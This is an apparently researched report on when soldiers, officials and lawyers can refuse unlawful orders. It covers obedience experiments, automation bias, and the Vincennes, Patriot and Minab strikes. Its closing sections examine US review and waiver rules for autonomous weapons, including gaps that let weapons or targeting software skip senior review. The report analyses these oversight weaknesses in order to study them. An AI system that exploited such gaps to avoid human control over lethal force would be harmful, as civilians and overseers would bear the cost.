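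The operator can't see the paperwork, and the argument fails if somebody in Washington has approved an exception. The operator can ask for proof that the weapon passed its tests, but must do so quickly, because the court-martial manual requires immediate compliance unless the order allows for delay. Even if the tests never happened and no exception exists, the illegality is still the hidden kind that Halevy set aside, and a court would probably excuse an operator who obeyed. A commander is in a better position to refuse, because whoever decides on an attack must take precautions, which is difficult with a weapon whose behaviour is unknown.

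The last order requires an official in Washington to approve a lawful weapon for service after it has passed its legal review and tests. The official believes that if two rival armies both field such swarms, a false alarm could start a major war before any human steps in. The law of armed conflict has no general rule against weapons that make war more likely. Under the court-martial manual, people in uniform cannot use conscience, religion or personal philosophy to justify disobeying an otherwise lawful order.

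An official whose job is to exercise judgment can decline to approve a weapon, so any of the three who must approve an autonomous weapon can withhold a signature without disobeying anybody. If the secretary of defense then orders them to sign, fear of a catastrophe, such as the weapon starting a war, gives them no legal ground to refuse. A tester ordered to certify that a weapon passed its trials has better legal protection if the weapon failed, because knowingly making a false official statement is a crime.

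### What soldiers, civilians and lawyers can do instead

According to the Orders Project, a soldier with doubts about an order can file a formal complaint against a commanding officer or report the concern to the Pentagon's inspector general or members of Congress. A federal statute forbids reprisals for reports to the inspector general or Congress, but it does not protect a soldier who refuses the order. An operator may write to a senator about a swarm of AI weapons but must still switch it on if the order is lawful.

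In Haiti in 1994, Captain Lawrence Rockwood feared for the inmates of the national penitentiary in Port-au-Prince and complained to an inspector general that American forces were not inspecting it. The complaint changed little, and he left his post to inspect the prison himself. Although his motive was to prevent abuse, a court-martial convicted him, and the military appeals court upheld the conviction in 1999.

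Soldiers can't simply leave, either. Enlisted troops serve for a fixed term. An officer may offer to resign, but must keep obeying orders until the service releases them.

Civilian officials can resign at once, and the worst they normally face for refusing an order is losing their job. Career civil servants have some protection against this. Federal law bars agencies from punishing them for refusing an order that would make them break a law, rule or regulation, or for reporting "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The protection for reporting comes closest to covering someone who thinks a lawful weapon is too risky. A documented fault that makes drones attack their own side might qualify, but a general fear of an arms race probably would not.

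These protections have large gaps. They exclude officials in policy-making posts, so they would probably not help the two under secretaries who review autonomous weapons. The president can dismiss both at will. An employee with classified evidence can take it to an inspector general, but giving it to a newspaper may be a crime. Civil servants who suffer reprisals usually turn first to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency. President Donald Trump dismissed its head, Hampton Dellinger, in 2025.

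Military lawyers, known as judge advocates, advise commanders on whether an attack or a weapon is legal, but they cannot veto either. Federal law forbids anyone in the Defense Department to interfere with their independent advice, so in principle a lawyer can safely refuse to rewrite an opinion. The commander can still ignore the opinion, but after a clear written warning would find it hard to claim ignorance in court. Maurer (2025), in *JAGs Alone Can’t Defend Rule of Law*, argues that institutional obstacles keep lawyers in tactical units from being a reliable barrier against misuse of the military.

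### The removal of the senior lawyers and the boat strikes

In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, Lieutenant Generals Joseph Berger and Charles Plummer. The Navy's top lawyer had already left, though many accounts say Hegseth fired all three. Rear Admiral Lia Reynolds, the Navy's acting top lawyer, stayed, according to *'People Are Very Scared'* (2025). Hegseth said he wanted lawyers who give sound constitutional advice and "don't exist to attempt to be roadblocks", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?* reports.

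Senator Mazie Hirono and other senators wrote to Hegseth that the removals appeared to violate the law on independent advice. The passage they quoted to support this allegation forbids interference with advice but does not mention dismissal. A secretary can choose his senior staff for good reasons. But a lawyer who has watched two superiors lose their posts, and heard the word "roadblocks", may write a more cautious opinion without being asked to.

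The first large test came that September, when American forces began destroying boats in the Caribbean, and later the Pacific, that the government said were carrying drugs. Army Times' *Lawmakers urge troops to refuse illegal orders in video* (2025) cites an NBC News report that Southern Command's senior lawyer had concluded in August that the strikes would be unlawful, and that the Justice Department overruled this opinion. Two former government lawyers writing in Just Security see the strikes as evidence of a "historic collapse" in the deference that the Pentagon once gave its lawyers.

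PBS's *Military personnel seek legal advice on whether Trump ordered missions are lawful* cites a Washington Post report that the Justice Department also wrote a classified memo arguing that troops who took part in the strikes would not be in legal jeopardy. Such a memo would make it much harder to prove that a soldier knew the strikes were illegal. It would also make it harder to refuse, because the soldier would have to contradict government lawyers whose reasoning is secret.

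The most serious dispute is about the second strike on 2 September 2025, the day of the first strike. The White House has confirmed the second strike, and lawmakers who saw the video said it killed two survivors. The Hill's *Fears grow inside military over illegal orders after follow-up boat strike* cites reports that Hegseth had ordered troops to "kill everybody". He denied this, and lawmakers said that Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, told them he had received no such order. If the two men were shipwrecked and out of the fight, attacking them was what the Pentagon's manual calls clearly illegal. The administration's supporters say the target was the boat and its cargo, and that the men might have been able to carry on.

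The Hill reported that staff officers who planned the strikes, and people who had to designate those aboard as threats, called The Orders Project for advice. Their calls show that people inside the operation were worried about its legality, but most of them could not have determined on their own whether it was legal.

The strikes continued. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade* reports that in September 2026 the UN special rapporteur Ben Saul counted 68 and called them "serial extrajudicial killings". As many as 250 people have died. Saul's finding carries weight, but no court has to follow it. In November the House of Representatives voted 211 to 204 to send articles of impeachment against Hegseth to a committee. The articles cited the strikes, which Hegseth calls lawful.

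According to an inspector general's report, Southern Command paused the strikes in late June 2026, partly to help Venezuela after an earthquake and partly to evaluate its procedures. When it resumed them in August, it had new guidance for identifying boats before an attack. The command will not say what it changed or whether concern about innocent victims played a part.

### Why did Admiral Holsey leave?

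Admiral Alvin Holsey ran Southern Command when the boat strikes began. In October 2025 he announced that he would leave, and he stepped down in December after about a year in a post that usually lasts three. The New York Times and CNN reported, citing unnamed sources, that he had raised concerns about the strikes, according to MS NOW's *Key U.S. admiral parts ways with Hegseth’s Pentagon amid controversial boat strikes*. Five people later told Reuters that Hegseth had pushed him out because of frustration with the command, according to ANSA's *Lascia il comandante delle forze Usa in America Latina 'silurato da Hegseth'*.

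According to the Republican congressman Mike Rogers, Holsey told senior lawmakers behind closed doors that his decision to leave had nothing to do with the operations under his command. Dawn's *Donovan named as new head of US forces in Latin America* (2025) noted that neither Holsey nor Hegseth had publicly given a reason by late December. Holsey may have objected, and Hegseth may have forced him out, but the public evidence doesn't show that he refused an order. If he left in protest, he gave up his power over the strikes without telling the public why.

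### The lawmakers' video

On 18 November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all military or intelligence veterans, released a 90-second video telling troops that they "can refuse illegal orders". The lawmakers did not say which orders they meant. Trump accused them of seditious behaviour "punishable by DEATH", and later told Fox News he was not threatening them. Federal prosecutors tried to charge them with interfering with the loyalty, morale or discipline of the armed forces, according to an unnamed source cited in ČT24's *Soudce zablokoval snahu Pentagonu degradovat Kellyho kvůli videovzkazu vojákům*. In February 2026 a grand jury refused to indict them.

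Hegseth personally pursued one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly. As a retired Navy captain, Kelly remains under the Pentagon's jurisdiction, unlike the other five (Fox News, *Federal judge blocks Pentagon from demoting Mark Kelly over controversial military video*). Hegseth censured him on 5 January and began proceedings to reduce his retired rank, which would also cut his pay. On 12 February Judge Richard Leon blocked the punishment while Kelly's lawsuit continues, finding that Kelly would probably win his free speech claim. Hegseth appealed, according to Military Times' *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Kelly’s punishment for unlawful orders video* (2026).

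At the appeal hearing on 7 May, the government's lawyer conceded that Kelly had never told troops to disobey lawful orders. The case rested on Hegseth's inference that Kelly meant this, according to Law&Crime's *Astounded judges force DOJ lawyer to concede that Sen. Kelly never said*. Judge Nina Pillard remarked that the Naval Academy teaches every student the rule Kelly had stated. Cole (2026), in *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly*, reports that a second judge was also sceptical of the government and the third was partly sympathetic to it. *Hegseth ouster stalls, but Kelly feud goes on* reports that the appeal was still undecided in mid-November.

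Leon's ruling protects a retired officer's speech, for now. It does not decide whether the boat strikes were legal or whether anyone could lawfully have refused to carry them out. Serving officers have much less freedom even to talk about refusing orders. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld the court martial of Howard Levy, an Army doctor who had refused to train Special Forces medics and had publicly criticised the Vietnam War.

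## Why do most people comply under pressure, and what helps them refuse?

People who have the right to refuse an order can still find it hard to do so. In experiments since the 1960s, many people kept hurting a stranger because someone in charge told them to, even though they could stop at any time without penalty. The share who continued ranged from almost none to almost all, depending on conditions that an army could also create.

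### Milgram's shock machine

In 1961 and 1962 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, recruited local people for what he called a study of memory. Each volunteer, as the teacher, had to give a learner in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer. The shocks began at 15 volts and rose in 30 steps to 450. The machine was a fake, and the learner, who cried out and demanded to be released, worked for Milgram. When a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter answered from a script of four replies, starting with "please continue" and ending with "you have no other choice, you must go on".

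In the standard version of Milgram's experiment, 25 of 40 volunteers went to 450 volts. Milgram ran more than 20 variations, which *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) compares using his data sheets from the Yale archive.

| Situation | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else gives the shocks while the volunteer reads the questions | 37 of 40 |
| Standard version | 25 of 40 |
| The experimenter leaves and tells the volunteer to carry on | 9 of 40 |
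| Two experimenters disagree about whether to continue | 4 of 20 |
| The learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 |
| The volunteer chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

Milgram's 1974 book gives zero, not four, for the disagreeing experimenters. The groups are too small to rank the lower rows against each other, since a result of 4 out of 20 could come from a true rate anywhere between about 6 and 44 percent. But all of those rows are well below the standard version. The three researchers pooled data from 740 volunteers and found that, after allowing for other differences, obedience was lower in each of three conditions: when the experimenter was absent, when experimenters disagreed and when peers refused.

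The top row matters most for a military staff, whose members can contribute to an attack without firing anything. An analyst adds a building to a target list, a planner assigns a missile to it, or the operator switches on the forty drones and never sees what they hit.

Milgram's work has serious faults. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 review, argues that he adjusted his procedure until it produced high compliance and then reported the results selectively. Tape recordings show the experimenter pressing volunteers well beyond the four scripted replies, and many volunteers suspected that the shocks were not real. These faults weaken the headline compliance figure more than the comparisons between variations of the experiment, because most variations shared them. The comparisons are still not fully reliable, since Milgram's notes suggest that volunteers found some variations harder to believe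 than others.

### Later tests in laboratories and hospitals

No ethics committee would now approve Milgram's full experiment, so Jerry Burger, a psychologist at Santa Clara University, stopped his version at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. Seventy percent of his volunteers were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 percent of Milgram's, a difference that could be due to chance, according to Medical Xpress (2008). Of Milgram's volunteers who passed 150 volts, 79 percent went to the end. At that rate, about 55 percent of all Burger's volunteers would have finished.

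Burger also had some volunteers watch a fellow teacher refuse at 90 volts. About 63 percent of them still continued, which was not significantly lower than the rate among volunteers who saw no one refuse. Milgram had used two refusers, and only 4 of his 40 volunteers continued to the end. One refuser may not be enough, or the effect may be less reliable than Milgram's result suggests.

In the 1960s, Charles Hofling tested whether nurses in a working hospital would obey an order that broke the rules. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a researcher telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, claimed to be a doctor none of them had met, and told them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug. The label gave 10 milligrams as the daily maximum, hospital rules did not allow telephone orders, and the drug was not on the ward's approved list. Still, 21 of the 22 set out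 to give the pills, which were harmless, before an observer stopped them.

About half of the nurses who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high, so they failed to check it rather than chose to obey. The others assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, and 31 said they would refuse. A commander should therefore give little weight to what a crew says about whether they would refuse a bad order.

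In a 1977 version, far fewer nurses complied. Researchers telephoned 18 nurses, used the name of a doctor they knew, and ordered an overdose of Valium, a familiar drug. The nurses were free to talk to colleagues, and only two prepared to give it. Because the researchers changed the doctor, the drug and the freedom to consult all at once, their study cannot show which change made the difference. In a 2020 simulation, 24 of 48 emergency teams followed a senior doctor's wrong drug order, which suggests that the problem persists.

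### Obedience or shared aims?

Milgram thought that people who accept an authority come to see themselves as its instruments and stop feeling responsible for what they do. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, think his volunteers cooperated because they identified with the experimenter's scientific aims. They point out that of the four scripted replies the experimenter gave to volunteers who hesitated, only the last is a plain order, and volunteers who heard it nearly always refused. They also had 14 professional actors go through the procedure in character, without telling them what it would involve. The more a character identified with the experimenter over the learner, the stronger the shocks that character gave. This result is suggestive, but it is limited evidence because the sample was small and the participants were playing parts.

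Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, defend Milgram. They argue that telling volunteers they had no choice may have failed because it contradicted an earlier promise that they could leave. They also cite an experiment in which people obeyed just as much when they thought they were in a commercial marketing test, which is hard to explain by devotion to science. In their own study in Poland, 36 of 40 volunteers went to 150 volts, compared with 31 of 40 among those who had first spent about eight minutes teaching the learner. The difference could be due to chance, though the experimenter had to urge those who had taught more often.

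Each explanation probably holds for some people, and they suggest different remedies. If operators obey because they feel like instruments, an army could hold each of them personally responsible for a decision. If they comply because they believe in the mission, personal responsibility may change little, and they may act without an order. The failure of the last reply is weak evidence about soldiers, who hear plain orders every day and cannot walk out.

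Direct evidence on soldiers is scarce. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025) put 53 Belgian officer cadets in a brain scanner and repeatedly ordered them to shock a stranger's hand, shown on a screen. Each shock earned five cents, which went to charity in the cadets' case. The cadets disobeyed less often than 56 civilians who had done the same task. Nobody had disobeyed in pilot runs because participants thought refusing would spoil the study, so the researchers began telling them that the decision was theirs.

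### When the advice comes from a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. Hofling's nurses made a similar mistake when they relied on a doctor and did not read the label.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The members of the public were all 25 or under and had some university education. Each person had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, sometimes a wrong one, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human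 analyst, and could change their answer.

In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimate that cadets followed the bad advice in 8.3 percent of their decisions and the public in 18.2 percent.

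The cadets also paid more attention to quality, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or machine, as well tested.

Both groups rejected correct advice in roughly 45 percent of trials, but this figure is probably too high because the researchers counted anyone who kept their first answer as having rejected the advice. The 702 members of the public did five easy rounds each and should have had AI advice in four-ninths of them, or 1,560 trials, which is close to the 1,592 in the comparison. The count therefore seems to include people who had agreed with the AI from the start.

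The study cannot show that training in AI explains the cadets' better results. Knowledge of AI did not predict who followed bad advice. The cadets volunteered for the survey, most were men, and they took it three years after the public did, when people had more experience with AI tools.

The experiment also leaves out most of what makes refusal hard. Nobody gave the cadets an order or outranked them in the task, and a mistake killed no one. They were students who lacked an officer's years of experience with a system that is nearly always right. That experience matters because a 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more of these errors when a machine is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Because a recommendation always arrived before anyone could change an answer, the researchers could not measure how often people miss a problem when the machine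 gives no recommendation.

Together, the two studies of cadets suggest that military training may help people question advice without helping them disobey an order. But the tasks and countries differed, so this is only a guess.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off from an airport that military aircraft also used, and the ship's crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter diving to attack.

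The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported that it was descending. The investigators blamed stress and the crew's unconscious tendency to fit the data to the attack they expected. Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

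Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that distrusting a machine can be as deadly as trusting one. They exaggerate a little when they write that Aegis correctly identified an airliner. Its computers recorded the plane's height and signal, but the crew had to work out what these meant. Still, the case shows that accurate information may not help people who have already decided what they are looking at.

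One officer on the Vincennes called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning but did not wait. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, had concluded that the aircraft was no threat, but he did not contradict the Vincennes before it fired.

The opposite mistake happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American Patriot batteries, which shoot down missiles and aircraft, destroyed a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen in all.

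The British inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes on radar. The aircraft's friend-or-foe signal was not working, and the battery lacked the communications to check with others. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and the US Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

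The crew that shot down the F/A-18 may never have had a clear chance to refuse. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers but did not intend to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, readying the launchers allowed it to fire at what it had misidentified as a ballistic missile.

A Defense Science Board task force, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties during a campaign in which Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles. Suppose the software classified 99.99 percent of those sorties correctly and mistook the other one in 10,000 for missiles. It would raise about four false alarms for every nine real ones. Crews would still need to be sceptical, because an operator who trusted every alarm would be wrong about three times in ten.

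### What is known about AI's part in Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what is known comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on interviews with unnamed officials who took part in the investigation.

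The error began with old records kept by people. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard base, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a Guard facility. Satellite pictures had shown the school's separate walls and entrances since about 2017. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main database.

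Staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, entered the site and other possible targets into Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI targeting software, which grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven. The software cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and the school became a recommended target for the first day. According to the officials, some staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

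If the officials are right, people took the lack of a warning as a sign that somebody or something had checked. That is a form of automation bias that the West Point experiment could not test.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that nobody has shown that AI chose the school by itself. Reporters have not established whether an algorithm or a person moved the school up the target list. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven used Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications, but it is not known whether Claude did either for the school. The missiles were not autonomous weapons, since they flew to a place that people had approved.

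Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, says humans kept the final decision over what to attack. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final call at Minab. Both are probably right, but it is not known who approved the target, how long they had, or whether anyone raised a doubt. In the summer, President Trump still denied that American forces were responsible (AP, 2026).

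Political pressure left less time to raise doubts. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, leaving Central Command with one specialist instead of ten. No such specialist reviewed the school, although these reviews had become routine. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake. United Nations investigators found that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence" and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

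Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind each target. The function has reportedly caught some anomalies, so a machine can give people a reason to refuse as well as to comply.

### What makes refusal likelier?

These studies and accidents support five conditions for refusal, though not equally well.

| Condition | Support | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
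| A dissenting colleague | Moderate | Two refusing peers cut full obedience from 25 of 40 to 4 of 40 | One refuser made little difference in Burger's version |
| Independent information | Moderate | Most nurses refused an overdose of a drug they knew | Those nurses could also consult colleagues |
| A clear rule | Mixed | In the Belgian pilots, people disobeyed only once told they could | Hofling's nurses broke rules that forbade the order |
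| A safe channel | Weak | Fewer of Milgram's volunteers obeyed once the experimenter had left | He did not give them anyone else to turn to |
| Time | Weak | The Patriot crew would probably have seen the error if they had waited | None of the experiments varied time alone |

A colleague who objects shows that refusal is possible and makes it less lonely. The objector's rank probably matters too. Most volunteers stopped when two experimenters openly disagreed, but a subordinate officer's doubt did not keep the Vincennes from firing. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons ensures that a colleague is present, but not that the colleague will object.

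Information helps only if it comes from a separate source, as Petrov's knowledge of American war plans did. Suppose five people check a target and each has an even chance of spotting a mistake. All five will miss it only about 3 percent of the time if they check independently, but they will probably all miss it if they consult the same out-of-date database.

Rules seem to work better when people see others follow them. Hofling's nurses said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became angry if a nurse refused, so the ban on such orders no longer deterred them. The case of the Belgian pilots suggests that explicit permission to refuse can matter more than a written prohibition. An army could tell operators before each mission, not just in a manual, that they may hold fire if what they see does not match the briefing.

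The case for a safe channel rests mostly on what hospital staff report. *The role of organizational and professional cultures in medication safety*, a review of research on nurses, doctors and pharmacists, found that hierarchy made nurses and doctors less willing to report errors. New nurses went along with unsafe habits for fear of "rocking the boat". In the simulated births in *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, an obstetrician deliberately made mistakes, and junior staff challenged them mostly through hints. A tired commander in a noisy headquarters could easily miss hints like these.

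People may also find it easier to refuse when they don't have to defy someone to their face. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis of Milgram's variations in which an average of about 55 percent of participants obeyed to the end when stopping meant a direct clash with the experimenter, and about 11 percent when it did not. An operator's console could have a hold button that sends a doubtful target to a duty lawyer, so that nobody has to say no to the commander in person. That might work well for targets that can wait, but the operator would still need to notice that something was wrong before pressing the button.

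Extra time seems the most obvious condition for refusal, but it has the weakest experimental support. In a 2022 hospital simulation, 38 of 59 students challenged a senior doctor who kept making the same dangerous mistake, and those under a heavier mental load unexpectedly did so more often. Mental load is not the same as a deadline, but this result and the cases of Petrov and Arkhipov are reasons not to assume that pressure always silences people. Extra time probably helps when someone uses it to get new information, as the Patriot crew could have done by watching the Tornado turn. At Minab, the evidence had been available for years, but another ten minutes with the same screen would not have shown the decision-maker the school. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance,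 told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that the person making the final decision often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge a system's recommendation.

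## What approvals must an autonomous weapon pass, and who can waive them?

An operator who lacks the time and information to challenge a machine depends on people who examined it months earlier. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 specifies what they must examine. It lets any of three officials stop an autonomous weapon, but a fourth official can waive their review.

### Which weapons need senior review?

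The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires senior approval for an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development begins roughly when engineers have a preliminary design and start on the version they mean to build.

The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode for choosing their own targets. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx gun, that defend a base, or a ship or vehicle with people aboard, against very fast or very large attacks. These weapons may fire only at objects, not people. Supervised weapons that protect unmanned vehicles on operations are exempt under the same limit. Finally, the directive exempts weapons that act on objects without lethal or physical force, such as a jammer that picks out enemy drones by itself.

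The hypothetical swarm of forty drones needs both approvals because it hunts vehicles and has no defensive role. A semi-autonomous version would be exempt only if the army left out the autonomous mode, because a weapon with both modes needs senior review even if its crew never uses the autonomous one.

Exempting defensive weapons makes sense when a crew cannot approve each shot in time, but the Patriot batteries that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 were weapons of this kind. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can stop it before it does unacceptable damage, yet the crew that shot down one of those aircraft, a British Tornado, had only about a minute to act.

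Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles, or systems that are not weapons. Targeting software such as Maven would normally fall outside it, so such software can enter service without senior review, even though people may bomb the targets it recommends.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. That rule is hard to apply to software that changes every week. Suppose engineers update the swarm's software forty times, and each update changes how it classifies one image in 200. No single update looks substantial, but together they could make the software classify as many as one image in five differently from the approved version. The directive requires further testing and monitoring after changes, which should reveal the drift,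 but it sets no threshold at which many small changes together require a new review.

The service that wants an autonomous weapon first judges whether the weapon needs senior review. If it decides the weapon is exempt, it must document why. The service can ask a working group of officials from across the Pentagon for advice, but it doesn't have to, so the group may never see a weapon that was wrongly classed as exempt.

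### What the officials have to verify

The two reviews involve slightly different people and different evidence.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
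| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and tactics allow for it |
| Testing | Plans for realistic tests exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes in use and surroundings |
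| Correction | No separate check | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

At the design stage, the officials also check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended and, if it can't, will break off or ask an operator. A drone that drifts outside that area should therefore not attack what it finds there.

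The directive explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and that it does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. It gives no figure for how often a weapon may fail, so the three officials have to decide what is acceptable.

Test data may not help officials much. If the swarm's software mistook a tractor for an armoured vehicle in two trials out of a hundred, the true error rate could be anywhere between about 0.2 and 7 percent. If the drones came across 500 tractors during a campaign, they might attack anywhere from one to 35 of them. An official who wants a narrower range has to ask for more trials, which take time.

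The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports arms treaties, thought the 2023 revision could be read equally well as stricter requirements or as a road map to approval. The requirements tell a developer what to prepare. They also help an official who has doubts, because a specific objection such as "nobody has tested the drones against decoys" is easier to defend in a meeting than general unease about autonomous weapons.

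### How can a weapon skip senior review?

The vice chairman or any under secretary who takes part in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the provision a significant loophole.

Some exception is reasonable. If an enemy starts using a new drone that jamming cannot stop, troops may need a partly proven defense within weeks, and some would die during a four-month review. But almost any wartime request can look urgent to the unit that makes it. The deputy secretary also receives the monthly reports on how fast the Pentagon is deploying AI, which gives that office a reason to grant waivers.

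A waiver removes the senior approvals and the checks that go with them, while the armed services keep their separate duties to test their weapons, train the operators and have lawyers review the design. The army would still formally have to test a swarm that had a waiver, but no senior Pentagon official would have to confirm that the tests had taken place or that the results were good enough.

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy may have created another way to waive senior review. It set up the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements not set by statute, and senior review is one of these. However, the directive gives the power to waive that review to the deputy secretary, and it is unclear whether the board could waive it on its own authority. The board cannot waive the testing laws that Congress passed in the 1980s.

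Outsiders know little about how the review has worked in practice. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* describes the process under the original 2012 directive as "incredibly rigorous". But in 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review or every such weapon had received a waiver. If nobody had proposed one, the requirement may have discouraged developers from doing so, or exemptions may have covered everything the services wanted.

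### Has the new version of the directive appeared?

The update that President Trump ordered in June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), was due by 3 September. No public report of it had appeared by early December, so outsiders can consult only the 2023 version.

The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished an update without publishing it. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, so Congress should know which happened.

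Trump's instructions could produce a looser directive or a stricter one. The updated directive must fit a policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and officials could treat senior review as one of those barriers. But the same policy requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be controllable. The memorandum defines this as the ability to monitor how a system operates and what it does, and to "take corrective action as needed". A strict reading would rule out a swarm that searches a valley with no radio link to an operator, while a lenient reading could allow it because commanders can correct the software between missions.

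Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions while keeping its basic scheme. New definitions could still have large effects, because a broader definition of "specific target group" could reclassify the swarm as semi-autonomous and exempt it from senior review without any change to its software.

### Legal review in the United States and Britain

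Before a weapon enters service, lawyers must decide whether it is legal. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires any member state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty makes no exception for urgent need, but it lets each state choose its own procedure and does not require anyone to publish the result.

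Britain has joined the protocol, so its defence secretary cannot cancel the duty to review weapons while the country remains in the treaty. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and reviews its weapons under Pentagon policies that go back to 1974. An American defence secretary could rewrite those policies, although a weapon that breaks the law of armed conflict would still be illegal.

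In the United States, each service's own lawyers review the weapons it wants to buy, and the Pentagon's general counsel coordinates the reviews of autonomous weapons that need senior approval. Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2016 that it uses a single team of military lawyers from all three services, based at its Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre. The team advises at several stages of a purchase.

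American service lawyers may know a weapon and its users better than a central team would, but they belong to the organisation that wants it. A central team is under less pressure to approve the weapon and can review Army and Navy drones by the same standard. Neither country routinely publishes its reviews, so outsiders cannot tell which arrangement stops more bad weapons.

Britain added a policy for AI, JSP 936, in 2024. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), every part of the ministry has since nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that the organisation has suitable processes for applying its ethical principles and escalating problems. That job is broader than the American senior review because it covers all military AI, including software that only advises. But the ministry's description does not mention a power to veto particular weapons,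 which the three officials in Washington have.

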